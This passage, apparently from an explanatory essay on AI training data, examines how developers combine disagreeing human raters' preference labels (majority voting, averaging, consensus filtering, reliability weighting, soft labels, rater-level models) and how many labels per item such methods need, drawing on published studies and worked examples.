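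*SynthAVE* (2026) reports nearly the same figure for product labels in online shopping, where 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family contributes more than adding a new prompt. The panel did better than any single model there, but in Kohli's study the best single model usually beat the panel.

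These calculations treat the human majority as correct. If people split 55 to 45 on an item and all nine models choose the minority answer, the calculations would count nine correlated errors, even though 45 percent of people chose the same answer. The panel would still be a poor substitute for varied raters, because it would show agreement where people are divided.

A single model can try to predict how human raters would split instead of voting itself. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two ways of doing this on hate speech, emotions and the HelpSteer2 preference data. They either asked a model what percentage of people would choose a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. Asking for the percentage gave a closer estimate of the split in more than 90% of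 comparisons, though repeated answers were usually better at identifying the majority label. Running the same model many times is therefore a poor way to estimate how a group of people would split.

Training models on problems with a single checkable answer has greatly improved their reasoning, but it seemed to make them worse at recognizing divided opinion. On the items where people disagreed most, models with this training predicted the split worse than similar models without it in 82% of comparisons. They did slightly better than those models on randomly chosen items, where people agreed more. On HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, showing models five items with their human votes made their estimates of the split worse. Ni and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which are now well behind the best, so newer models may have improved.

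AI raters' labels carry some information about where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared human and AI labels on texts from 14 studies and found that models disagreed with people, and with one another, mostly on the texts that divided people. A developer could use disagreement between models to choose which items to send to more human raters. But models that disagree on the same items as people may still get the size of the split wrong, or misjudge who holds which view. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures will still predict the overall 50/50 split.

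AI raters may also agree more with one part of a human pool than with another. Jha had three models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google, judge a sample of MultiPref items twice, with the order of the responses swapped. The models reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of items. On the items where a model's verdict stayed the same, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When Jha included every item, the gaps were smaller, and for two of the models they were no longer clearly different from zero.

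On items where crowd and expert labels differed, the model that leaned most toward the crowd in Jha's study matched the crowd 46% of the time, the experts 34% and neither 20%. The models may lean this way because they learned from preference data that came mostly from crowdworkers, but Jha could not test this without knowing what they had trained on. If a developer added such models to a panel of crowdworkers and experts, the crowd's view would win more often, even though no more people held it.

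## What does each way of combining labels keep and discard?

Suppose five raters judge three items, each with a response A and a response B. They choose A by 5–0 on one item, by 4–1 on another and by 3–2 on the last. They also score each preference from 2 (A is much better) to −2 (B is much better). The table shows what a reward model would receive under six rules for combining these labels. "A" stands for a data row with A preferred and B rejected.

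| Rule | 5–0 item (scores 2, 2, 2, 1, 1) | 4–1 item (scores 2, 1, 1, 1, −2) | 3–2 item (scores 1, 1, 1, −2, −2) | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A | A | A | 3 |
| Mean score | A, by 1.6 | A, by 0.6 | B, by 0.2 | 3 |
| Unanimous items only | A | Nothing | Nothing | 1 |
| One random rater | A | A (80% chance) or B (20%) | A (60% chance) or B (40%) | 3 |
| Every label as its own example | A five times | A four times, B once | A three times, B twice | 15 |
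| Reliability weighting | A | Usually A | A or B, depending on the raters' records | 3 |

Majority voting produces three identical rows, so the reward model gets no sign that anyone preferred B.

Averaging keeps some information about how strongly raters feel. It reverses the majority result on the 3–2 item, because two raters strongly prefer B and three only slightly prefer A. But an average doesn't show whether anyone objected. Averaging also assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. A rater who calls every small difference "much better" has twice the influence of one who calls it "slightly better".

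Keeping only unanimous items removes disagreement by discarding the items that raters disagree on, and it discards more of them as the developer adds raters. If 90% of the rater pool would choose one label and 10% the other, five raters will all agree 59% of the time, but ten will all agree only 35% of the time. For a 60/40 split, the figures are 9% and 0.6%. Adding raters under this rule therefore produces a smaller dataset that looks more harmonious.

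Picking one rater's label at random for each item has the same effect as collecting only one label per item. It keeps the minority's share of the labels on average, but discards the record of which items raters disagreed on.

Turning every label into its own example keeps the count on each item. The reward model trains on contradictory rows for the same pair of responses, and its average penalty on the 4–1 item is lowest when it gives A a probability of 80%, the same target a soft label would set. However, items with more raters get more influence over training. And unless each row includes a rater's ID, the developer can't tell whether the person who chose B on the 4–1 item also chose B on the 3–2 item.

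### Weighting raters by their reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. The method has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by taking the majority label.
2. Work out how often each rater matches these guesses.
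3. Recalculate the probable label of each item, giving more weight to raters who match more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the five raters judge 100 items. Four of them match the majority label on 90 items each. The fifth, who likes detailed answers, matches it on 60. In a simple version of the method, with A and B equally likely at the start, a rater's weight is

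weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

This gives the first four raters a weight of 2.2 each and the fifth a weight of 0.4, so it would take six raters like her to outweigh one of the others. To find the probability that A is the true label, the developer adds the weights of the raters who chose A, subtracts the weights of those who chose B, and puts the result into the same curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses. If the fifth rater is the one who chose B on the 4–1 item, the total is 8.4 and the probability of A is 99.98%, even though one rater in five preferred B.

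Repeating the steps can lower her weight further. On some items, two of the regular raters chose A, two chose B, and she decided the majority. The regular raters' weights cancel out, leaving only her small weight, so the winning label gets a probability of 60%. In the next round, she gets credit for 0.6 of a match on each of these items instead of a full match. If her estimated accuracy ever fell below 50%, her weight would become negative, and her vote for B would count as evidence for A.

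Dawid and Skene's full model estimates each rater's error rates separately for each true label. It can therefore identify a rater who too often labels safe responses unsafe but rarely labels unsafe responses safe.

The method works well when the items have correct answers and most raters are competent. Suppose the 3–2 item has a factual answer, and the three raters who chose A are each 60% accurate while the two who chose B are each 90% accurate. The method gives B a probability of 96%, and overruling the majority is probably right.

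For matters of taste, the same calculation can make a consistent dissenter look like a poor rater. Someone who flipped a coin on four items out of five and followed the majority on the fifth would also match the majority about 60% of the time, and would get the same weight as the careful rater who likes detail. The method assumes that each item has one true label, so it can't represent two groups who want different things. It can also penalize an expert. A jeweller who disagrees with four laypeople about whether gold rusts will look unreliable unless the data include other people who share her knowledge, or items with known answers.

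A developer can reduce this problem by asking raters some questions twice. The rater who flips a coin will often contradict herself, while the rater who likes detail usually won't.

### Comparing the rules in training

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these rules by training language models on the results. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale. The prompts concerned gender, and many of the responses were offensive because they came from a model without safety training.

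The 1,761 distinct responses had an average of 3.1 raters each. Raters gave different scores about 85% of the time, but this includes cases where one person chose "agree" and another "strongly agree" on the five-point scale.

Some groups gave systematically different ratings. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. These differences are smaller than they may sound. If 40% of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean about 35% of men did.

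Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on ratings from different groups, using equal numbers from each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on average than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. So the choice of raters affected the models, though people within each group also disagreed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group.

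The rule for combining ratings had a larger effect. The table shows how much each version of the data reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models. The last column gives the number of toxicity labels each rule leaves, estimated from the number of responses and the rate of disagreement.

| Rule | Reduction in toxicity | Labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Mean rating, rounded | 0.229 | 1,761 |
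| Majority rating | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| One random rater | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus only | 0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that keeping every rating is about 53% more effective than majority voting. The first claim goes beyond their results because the training sets differed greatly in size. Requiring full consensus left about a twentieth as many labels as keeping every rating, and a model would probably have learned less from so few examples, however the developer had chosen them.

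The number of labels can't explain everything, because the mean did almost as well as keeping every rating while using a third as many labels. This result also counts against the idea that preserving dissent made the difference, because the mean hides disagreement about as thoroughly as a majority label does. Using one random rater's label preserves the minority's share of the labels, but did slightly worse than majority voting.

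A simpler explanation is that some of the labels were noisier than others. With about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so their majority rating was often one person's rating. The mean is more reliable because it uses all the ratings. If this is right, the experiment mainly shows the benefit of using every rating collected.

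Another of their experiments supports using more of the information in each rating. Models trained on the full five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged the ratings into three categories and 0.198 when they kept only "agree" and "disagree". The two-category version dropped neutral ratings, so it also had fewer examples.

A model can become less toxic without representing minorities better. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer by the same standard, which may be closer to some groups' views than to others'. Black participants were more likely than White participants to find the same responses emotionally aware. A model that learned their standard could satisfy them and still score lower with a stricter judge. To find out which rule represents minorities best, researchers would have to train a model with each rule on the same amount of data, then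 ask people in the minority which model they prefer.

Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, even from the version with every rating, for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same score on all five qualities. These are reasonable signs of carelessness, but someone who felt neutral about everything would also have given the same score on all five.

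### Choosing one winner from a small panel

Picking a single winner can make one response look much more popular than the rest when people accept several of them. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, most of the 107 prompts had more than one acceptable response. Picking one winner per prompt gave the response in position A 57 wins, B 36 and C 14. But A had majority approval on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. B also received the most approvals overall, with 220 to A's 212.

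Ties probably explain much of A's apparent lead. With only three raters per prompt, responses often receive the same number of approvals. If raters had accepted every response at random 65% of the time (the overall acceptance rate) and ties had gone to the response listed first, A would have won about 56 times, B 31 and C 19. This is close to what Chua and colleagues found. A reward model trained on the winners would learn to favour whatever the A responses had in common, even though the raters liked the B responses just as much.

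*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what a majority label hides in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half. In the test set, 405 of the 950 contested posts (42.6%) had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels. All three crowdworkers agreed that these posts were objectionable but disagreed about how bad they were.

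The researchers consider this a difference in thresholds rather than carelessness. Some evidence comes from the words crowdworkers highlighted to justify their labels. When two people chose different labels for one of these posts, more than half of the words they highlighted were usually the same, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They had evidently noticed the same things but judged them differently.

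But the highlights don't rule out error, because someone can notice the right words and still misunderstand the difference between "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to separate error from a real difference in thresholds. If the raters had all agreed about every post but each had chosen the wrong label 20% of the time, about 49% of the posts would still have had mixed labels, close to the observed rate.

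They also trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018: one on majority labels, one on soft labels and one on each rater's own labels. All three matched the majority label much less often on contested posts than on unanimous ones. The gap was 22 points for the first two versions and 28 for the third.

Part of that gap is unavoidable, since a two-to-one majority may not hold with different raters. If two thirds of the pool would choose one label and one third another, a second panel of three would reach the same majority only 74% of the time. Discarding the dissent made little difference to how often the model matched the majority, but it raised the probability the model gave its wrong answers. For posts on the border between "hateful" and "offensive", that probability averaged 71% when the model was trained on majority labels, 65% with soft labels and 50% with individual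 raters' labels.

### The case for removing conflicting pairs

Many developers remove contested items on purpose, and the best evidence in their favour comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They work for Skywork, a Chinese AI company, and gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. They used 26 million of these to train eight reward models. The filtering had two stages:

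- In the first, trained raters followed detailed guidelines, used search engines and AI models to check facts, and discarded pairs if they couldn't tell which response was better. AI models then labeled similar pairs, using the human labels as examples.
- In the second, the researchers trained a reward model on the human-checked labels and used it, along with other models, to decide which of the remaining pairs to keep.

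In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs barely changed a reward model's benchmark scores, while adding filtered pairs kept improving them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in pairs they had discarded. Adding these pairs raised their best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. If the discarded labels had been as sound as the others, reversing them should have made the model worse, so many were probably mistakes by the benchmarks' standards.

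Conflicting pairs may also teach reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting. Liu and colleagues found this tendency in early experiments with models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences, but they say they didn't study it enough to include it among their main results. It may occur because, when similar responses win in some rows and lose in others, their content no longer predicts the label, and a model can reduce its penalty only by finding some accidental pattern.

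This is good evidence for removing wrong labels, but we can learn little from it about raters who disagree with the majority after careful thought. Liu and colleagues put all the pairs that people had originally labeled into the first stage, which covered fewer than a million pairs. The tens of millions in the second stage had labels from AI models or other automatic methods. The discovery that 12 million of those pairs were nearly useless showed that automatic labels can be poor, not that raters in the minority are usually wrong.

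The benchmarks are also unsuited to detecting the loss of minority views. Many of their questions have a correct answer, such as the solution to a math problem. One benchmark uses real people's choices between chatbot responses, and the filtered data helped there too. The main 8-billion-parameter model predicted 77.3% of those choices, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models. But a reward model gets the highest score on such a test by always predicting the more popular response, so discarding every minority preference wouldn't lower its score.

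Liu and colleagues accept that their guidelines may miss minority preferences and one reward model may be unable to represent people who want different things. Fewer than 20 trained raters, including some of the researchers, produced the human labels that guided the whole process. The filter removed pairs as inconsistent when they conflicted with what a model had learned from those few people.

Companies also filter for agreement when they build products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These chatbots can send a picture during a conversation without being asked. Whether a picture would be welcome is subjective, so Meta had several people review each example and kept only those with high agreement. The reviewers had to agree both that the moment was suitable for a picture and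 that the image prompt fitted the conversation.

Wanting agreement here is sensible because an unwanted picture can be annoying, but dropping contested examples doesn't give the reviewers who objected a veto. If two of three reviewers want a picture and one doesn't, a veto would train the chatbot not to send one. Removing the example gives the chatbot no training on such moments, so it may still send a picture.

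Meta also filtered out some pairs of responses before anyone judged them. Nie and colleagues limited how much the two responses could differ in length and number of emojis, to stop the reward model from learning superficial habits. Length was the most common apparent cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so a filter like this may keep much of the disagreement out of the data.

### When is it right to discard dissent?

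Coyne argues that the answer depends on which of three roles the raters have. They can be an *extension* of the developer, applying her standards to more cases than she has time to judge. They can provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have *authority*, meaning their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if she disagrees, much as a legislature's vote does.

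The table combines his examples with what each role implies for a minority label.

| Role of the raters | Example | Can the developer discard dissent? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Yes, if she has a clear policy |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Yes, if most raters are competent |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | No, because she wants to know how people are divided |
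| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | Sometimes, as the result of a fair vote |

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, in 2022, it used raters mainly as an extension of its researchers' own judgment. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them. Majority voting, reliability weighting and filtering make sense for this purpose. For example, if the policy is to keep answers short, a vote for the 356-word necklace answer is an error.

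The same year, Anthropic's researchers instead let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes this as using raters for evidence. Outvoting or down-weighting the minority is reasonable when the question is factual, for the reasons Condorcet gave. But if the question is what people find offensive, the developer needs the vote split itself, so reporting a 60/40 split as a majority label would be a measurement error.

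Authority is the hardest case. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual way to settle disagreements, and that many people think it gives the losers a reason to accept the result, especially if they have other chances to win. This argument is weaker for a group that loses every time. On the 3–2 item, the two raters who preferred B might be in the majority on the next question. But if they like detailed answers and the other three don't, they will lose whenever the responses differ mainly in length. The vote also needs a random or representative pool of raters, because a majority of whichever crowdworkers were available has no special right to decide for everyone else.

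A developer who mixes these roles can defeat her own purpose. If she recruits raters to represent the public and then removes those who disagree with her, the remaining raters represent her own views. Coyne warns that this can also obscure who is responsible, because the company can say the public chose the model's behaviour when its own staff chose which members of the public to count. He adds that vague instructions can mix the roles unintentionally. If raters are told only to judge whether a response is "harmless", one may apply company policy, another her own view and a third what she thinks most people believe.

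His solution is to split the task into separate questions and handle the labels for each in the way that suits that question. For the necklace item, the developer could ask raters whether each answer is accurate and combine those labels by reliability, then ask which answer they prefer and keep the split in their preferences.

It is hard to decide which role applies to taste, the most common source of disagreement in preference data. Coyne leans towards extension for matters of style, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound. On that view, a developer can ignore the raters who like long answers, provided she admits that the preference for short ones is hers. But most developers also say they want to give users what they like. If so, the raters' choices are evidence about users' tastes, and discarding the 40% who chose the other answer removes information the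 developer wanted.

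## What is gained by keeping every rater's label, and how many labels does that take?

A developer who keeps every label can wait to choose whether her raters are extending her own judgment, giving her evidence or deciding for her, because she can compute a majority label or a mean at any time.

Perspectivism is the practice of keeping and modelling each rater's labels instead of reducing them to one truth. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) challenged the belief in a single correct label. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) described two versions of the approach. The weak version collects many labels per item in order to reach a better single label, while the strong version keeps them all through training and testing. Basile and colleagues don't limit the strong version to matters of taste. A single label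 can also hide a lot of doubt in medicine, where specialists who graded slides of ovarian cancer agreed with a kappa of only 0.25.

Xu and colleagues go further and argue that variation between raters should be kept as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). In their account, researchers first treated this variation as noise to remove, and later as a signal that could improve a model. Someone who values it only as a signal can discard it when it doesn't improve a model's scores. Xu and colleagues would still keep it, because they think preference data should record how people's values differ. They compare this to a court that decides by majority and still publishes the dissenting opinions.

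Their argument applies to considered disagreements between raters, not to misclicks, and they concede that the two are hard to tell apart. They also accept that keeping the variation costs more, but they don't say how many labels would be enough.

### What the datasets record

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail in published data. The table shows the necklace item at each level, with invented raters.

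| What the dataset includes | What a reader would find for the necklace item |
|---|---|
| One label | The short answer won |
| Shares | 75% chose the short answer |
| Each label with an anonymous rater ID | Raters 12, 40 and 71 chose the short answer, rater 88 the long one |
| The same, with facts about the raters | Rater 88 is a 52-year-old jeweller |

The third level is the first that lets a reader check whether rater 88 also prefers long answers elsewhere.

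Prabhakaran and colleagues used datasets that keep every rater's label to measure how well majority labels represent individual raters. In one dataset, 82 raters marked emotions in Reddit comments. For disgust, 27 of them had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. In another dataset, on whether texts were positive or negative, agreement was similarly low for about a third of the 1,481 raters.

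Some of these people may have been careless, and rare labels can also easily produce low kappas. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran report that raters marked each of the six emotions on only about 2% to 4% of comments, and that six of the 82 raters had labeled fewer than 100 comments in the training data. Differences between groups were much smaller than differences between individuals. In the positive-or-negative data, the average kappa with the majority label was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, with a standard deviation of about 0.26 within each group.

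Newer datasets often include raters' reasons as well. In one, four people scored how close two questions were in meaning, from −5 to 5, and explained each score. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave −1, −3, 5 and 4.

### Training on the split

The simpler way to train on such data is to use soft labels. For the necklace item, the penalty is then the average of the two answers' penalties, weighted by their vote shares. It is 0.56 if the model predicts 75% for the short answer, 0.69 if it predicts 50% and 0.79 if it predicts 95%, so the model does best by matching the vote. With only the majority label, the penalty would keep falling as the prediction approached 100%.

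A soft label records how many raters disagreed, but not which ones. Rater-level models keep that information by predicting each person's label separately. Davani and colleagues trained one on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. About three of 18 raters had judged each post for hate speech. The model used the same layers to process the text for all raters, then a small final layer for each rater to predict that person's yes-or-no label.

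Keeping every rater's label can help even if the developer only wants the majority label. Suppose two posts contain the same insult. Three strict raters judge the first post and three lenient raters judge the second, so the majority labels contradict each other, although every rater was consistent. A model that predicts each rater's label can learn that some raters are strict, while a model trained only on majority labels has to treat the contradiction as noise.

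The benefit was real but small. The rater-level model scored 59.5 out of 100 at predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. The score combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful. The rater-level model took only 9% longer to train than the majority model. Eighteen separate models took almost eight times as long to train as the majority model, and they scored 53.5 because each learned from only one person's labels. On the Reddit data, the rater-level model beat the majority model on only two of six emotions, and the results overlapped a lot between training runs.

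The gain in predicting disagreement was more reliable. When the model's 18 predicted votes were split, the real raters had usually been split too. The spread of the predicted votes tracked real disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's confidence did, and the same was true for almost all the emotions.

### Choosing whose votes count

Once a model can predict each person's vote, its user can choose whose votes count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for this and tested it on toxic comments. The user describes a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment and combines their ratings. It repeats the draw many times, so the user can check how often a different jury of the same make-up would decide differently.

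Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with this system. The share of non-White people on their juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

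The 14% is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Jury learning makes that choice visible but doesn't settle who should make it, and whoever chooses the jury can pick one that gives the answer they want. Gordon and colleagues defend the method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". The jurors' votes are also predictions, so if the dataset has only a few non-binary raters, giving non-binary jurors more seats repeats the views of those few people.

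A separate output for each rater becomes impractical with thousands of raters. Davani and colleagues suggested grouping raters who tend to agree, although the majority in each group still outvotes its dissenters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that models with one output per group did better than both majority-vote models and models of each individual, and required fewer resources to train.

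### Results from a shared contest

Researchers have compared these methods in a series of contests called Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which 15 teams entered. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inference. In one task, teams predicted the soft label for each item, and in the other they predicted each rater's label.

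The same system won both tasks overall. It used a large language model trained on more than 40 other datasets in which raters disagreed, and then on the contest data. To predict a rater's label, it was given as many of that person's earlier labels as possible in the prompt. These examples greatly improved its predictions. Demographic details made almost no difference, though nationality and ethnicity did help another team's smaller model. The top three systems in the soft-label task all predicted individual votes and then added them up, so predicting individuals seems to be a good way to predict the split.

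The best systems' lead varied by dataset. On the irony data, which had 506 raters, the winner got 28.9% of individual labels wrong. Always guessing the most common label would have got 31.6% wrong, so the winner had learned little about how individual raters differ from the majority.

On the irony soft labels, the winner's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for predicting the same split for every item. Part of that error is unavoidable because the irony items had about five labels each. If a pool of raters splits 70/30, the split in a random panel of five will differ from it by 17 points on average, so even a perfect prediction of the pool's split would be off by that much.

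Results were much better where the same four people had labeled every item. On the inference data, the best system had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the most common label. The system had far more labels from each person to learn from, and it also used the raters' written reasons, which may have revealed some of the labels.

### How many labels per item?

ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item, so researchers can use it to test how many labels this kind of training needs. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) trained a small language model on 2,179 of ChaosNLI's inference items and tested it on 467 others.

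Kohli first asked whether real votes are needed. Label smoothing is a free alternative that softens every majority label by the same amount, for example by giving the majority label 80% and the other two options 10% each. To compare the methods, Kohli calculated the entropy of the model's prediction for each item and correlated it with the entropy of the human votes. A high correlation means the model is unsure about the items that divide people.

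| Training target | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.487 |
| Smoothed majority label, best of five settings | 0.489 |
| Real soft label from 100 raters | 0.643 |

Smoothing fails here because it treats a unanimous item and an evenly split one alike, so the model can't learn which items are divisive. Heavy smoothing matched the vote splits on the most divisive third of items slightly better than real soft labels did, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice theirs. Real soft labels also did much better when Kohli trained on 80 of the raters' labels and tested against the other 20. They made little difference to how well the model predicted the majority label. It was right on 77.8% of items after training on soft labels and 76.9% after training on majority labels, a gap that chance could explain.

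Kohli then repeated the training with random subsets of each item's labels. In the next table, 0% is the result of training on majority labels and 100% is the result of training on all 100 labels.

| Labels per item | Improvement in matching the vote split | Improvement in identifying divisive items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
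| 100 | 100% | 100% |

About 10 labels per item were enough to match the overall distribution of votes well, but identifying the items that divide people took 20 to 50. Matching the distribution mostly depends on getting the share of the most popular label roughly right, which a few raters can do. Ranking items by how divisive they are is harder because, with three labels, a 60/40 item can easily look unanimous and a 90/10 item can look divided. With 20 labels, the 60/40 item will typically have about eight dissenters and the 90/10 item about two.

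The first row may matter most for developers. It shows that a model trained on soft labels from just three raters did better on both measures than a model trained on the majority labels of all 100.

A simple correction can make up for some of the missing labels. If ten raters split 9–1–0 over three options, the raw shares imply that nobody would ever choose the third. Adding a third of a vote to each option makes the shares about 85%, 12% and 3%. With this correction, ten labels matched the vote splits almost as well as a hundred did, but they were still worse at identifying divisive items.

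The two measures also improved at different rates on DICES, the chatbot-safety dataset. Three labels gave 90% of the improvement in matching the split and 62% of the improvement in identifying divisive items. Kohli used the same data to test Dawid and Skene's reliability weighting. It assigned a label with more than 99% confidence to 98% of the 350 conversations that nearly every rater had judged, although the raters had disagreed on most of them. Even with 20 labels per conversation, the result was little help in identifying which conversations were divisive.

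These thresholds are approximate because they varied between training runs. Kohli also used all 100 labels for each item in a separate set to decide when to stop training, so a developer with only ten labels per item would probably gain somewhat less.

### More items or more raters?

Kohli kept the items fixed, but a developer with a limited budget has to choose between more items and more labels on each. Suppose she has 1,000 labels for testing a model. Half of her prompts split the rater pool 90/10 and the other half split it 60/40, but she doesn't know which are which. The model picks the more popular response on 80% of each kind. She wants to measure that 80% and find the divisive prompts.

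| Plan | Standard error of the model's accuracy | Prompts she classifies correctly as divisive or not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 label each | 3 points | 50% (a guess) |
| 200 prompts, 5 labels each | 5 points | 75% |
| 100 prompts, 10 labels each | 6 points | 88% |
| 50 prompts, 20 labels each | 8 points | 95% |
| 10 prompts, 100 labels each | 13 points | Over 99% |

With one label per prompt, about 250 labels will favour the less popular response, the same as if every prompt split the pool 75/25. She can correct her accuracy figure for this, but she can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. With 20 labels per prompt, she can call a prompt divisive if at least five raters disagree with the rest, and she will be right 95% of the time, but she will have tested the model on only 50 prompts.

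Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice with a simulation of test sets for comparing two models:

1. For each imaginary item, draw a vote split at random, so that the splits vary roughly as they do in a real dataset.
2. Draw K human labels from that split, and K answers from model A, which follows the same split exactly.
3. Draw K answers from model B, which follows a mixture of the human split and random noise.
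4. Score both models against the human labels, and test whether A's lead is larger than chance would produce between two equally good models.

The experiments used budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 labels per item. The splits came from datasets on toxic comments, chatbot safety (DICES), offensive language across 21 countries, and tweets about jobs. The table gives the results for DICES when B's answers were 30% noise. For each measure, it shows the smallest budget needed to reliably identify A as better and the number of labels per item that worked best at that budget.

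| How the models are scored | Total labels | Best K | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often their most common answer matches the human one | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Which model is closer to the human split on more items | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Average distance from the human split | 500 | 80 | About 6 |
| KL divergence, which heavily penalizes missing an answer that people chose | 1,000 | 300 | About 3 |

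Majority accuracy favours more items because it only checks whether a model's top answer is right, so 20 labels on one item still give just one right-or-wrong result. More labels per item can even make the difference between the models harder to detect. Noise usually doesn't change which answer B gives most often, so when K is large, B's top answer is right nearly as often as A's. In a simulation of the toxicity data with 2,500 labels, A scored higher in 86% of runs with one label per item, but in only 56% with 25. The other three measures compare whole splits, which a handful of labels estimates poorly.

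Pandita and colleagues conclude that a budget of 1,000 labels or fewer is enough on at least one measure for every dataset they tried, nearly always with more than 10 raters per item. The case for more raters per item is convincing, but the largest values of K, the number of raters per item, are impractical because they leave only three conversations, too few to judge a chatbot's safety. Three are enough in the simulation because model B is equally noisy on every item, but a real model might do well on most topics and badly on one that the three conversations don't cover.

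Whether it is best to use many raters per item also depends on the statistical test. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead, the best number of raters per item (K) for average distance from the human split was between 1 and 10. They haven't checked the simulation against new human data because collecting enough labels would have exceeded their budget.

All of these thresholds come from classification, where raters put one text or conversation into a category. Neither study used pairwise preferences between chatbot responses. The arithmetic of sampling is the same for both, but it may be harder for models to learn why people prefer one long answer to another. Ten labels for the split and 20 to 50 for finding divisive items are therefore reasonable starting points for a preference dataset, but nobody has established them as requirements.

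### Costs and risks

The most obvious objection is cost, which Basile and colleagues put first in their own list of drawbacks. But a developer can publish or train on labels she has already bought at very little cost, and Kohli's results suggest that even three per item are worth keeping. She could also buy 20 labels for each of 500 randomly chosen items, for about $10,000 at a dollar per label, to find out how much her raters disagree before deciding whether to buy more.

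Privacy is harder to deal with. A rater-level model of hate speech is partly a model of what particular people find hateful, and Davani and colleagues warn that raters may not want to be linked to such judgments. Removing names isn't always enough. Two of the contest's datasets have only four raters each and give their age, gender, nationality and education, so someone who knew the research group might recognize them. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing anonymous IDs without personal details. Others could still study individual raters' habits, but they couldn't check whether the labels represent particular groups.

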